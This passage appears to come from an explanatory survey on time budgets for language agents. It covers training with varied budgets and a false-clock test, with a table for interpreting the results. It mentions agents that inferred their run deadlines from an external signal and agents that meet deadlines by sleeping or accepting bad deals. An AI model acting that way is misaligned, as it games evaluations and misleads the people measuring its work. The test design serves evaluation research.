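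As the negotiations showed, giving a model its remaining budget may not be enough, so training should vary the budget and make the reward depend on it. A model trained under only one cap can do well by learning one length. If the limit is in seconds, training should also vary the generation speed. Ma and colleagues multiplied the reported writing time by a changing factor to imitate faster and slower machines, which stops the model from relying on a fixed number of tokens per second. It is not yet known whether habits learned on short problems carry over to runs of several hours.

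The false-clock test for the Hopper's leap also works for language agents. The designer runs the same tasks with a true countdown, a false one, and no countdown. For example, if the real limit is 60 minutes, the false countdown might show 10 minutes left when 40 remain.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
| More runs finish on time with the true clock than with none | The agent uses the clock and can't replace it with its own estimate |
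| No difference between the true clock and none | The agent ignores the clock, can tell the time without it, or has more time than it needs |
| The agent wraps up early under the false clock | It follows the display |
| The agent carries on under the false clock | It ignores the display or has found the real time elsewhere |

Interpreting the last row requires checking the transcripts, because many agents can read the computer's clock. *AgentTime* also cites an investigation of agents believed to come from internal OpenAI runs, which used an external signal to infer when their runs would end. The designer should compare work quality as well as finishing times, since an agent can finish on time by sleeping or by accepting a bad deal.

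Of the studies here, only the negotiation experiments compared agents that saw an accurate countdown with agents that saw none, on otherwise identical tasks. Cognition's oversized context window is the closest example of a false clock, but nobody has published how often it changed the outcome.
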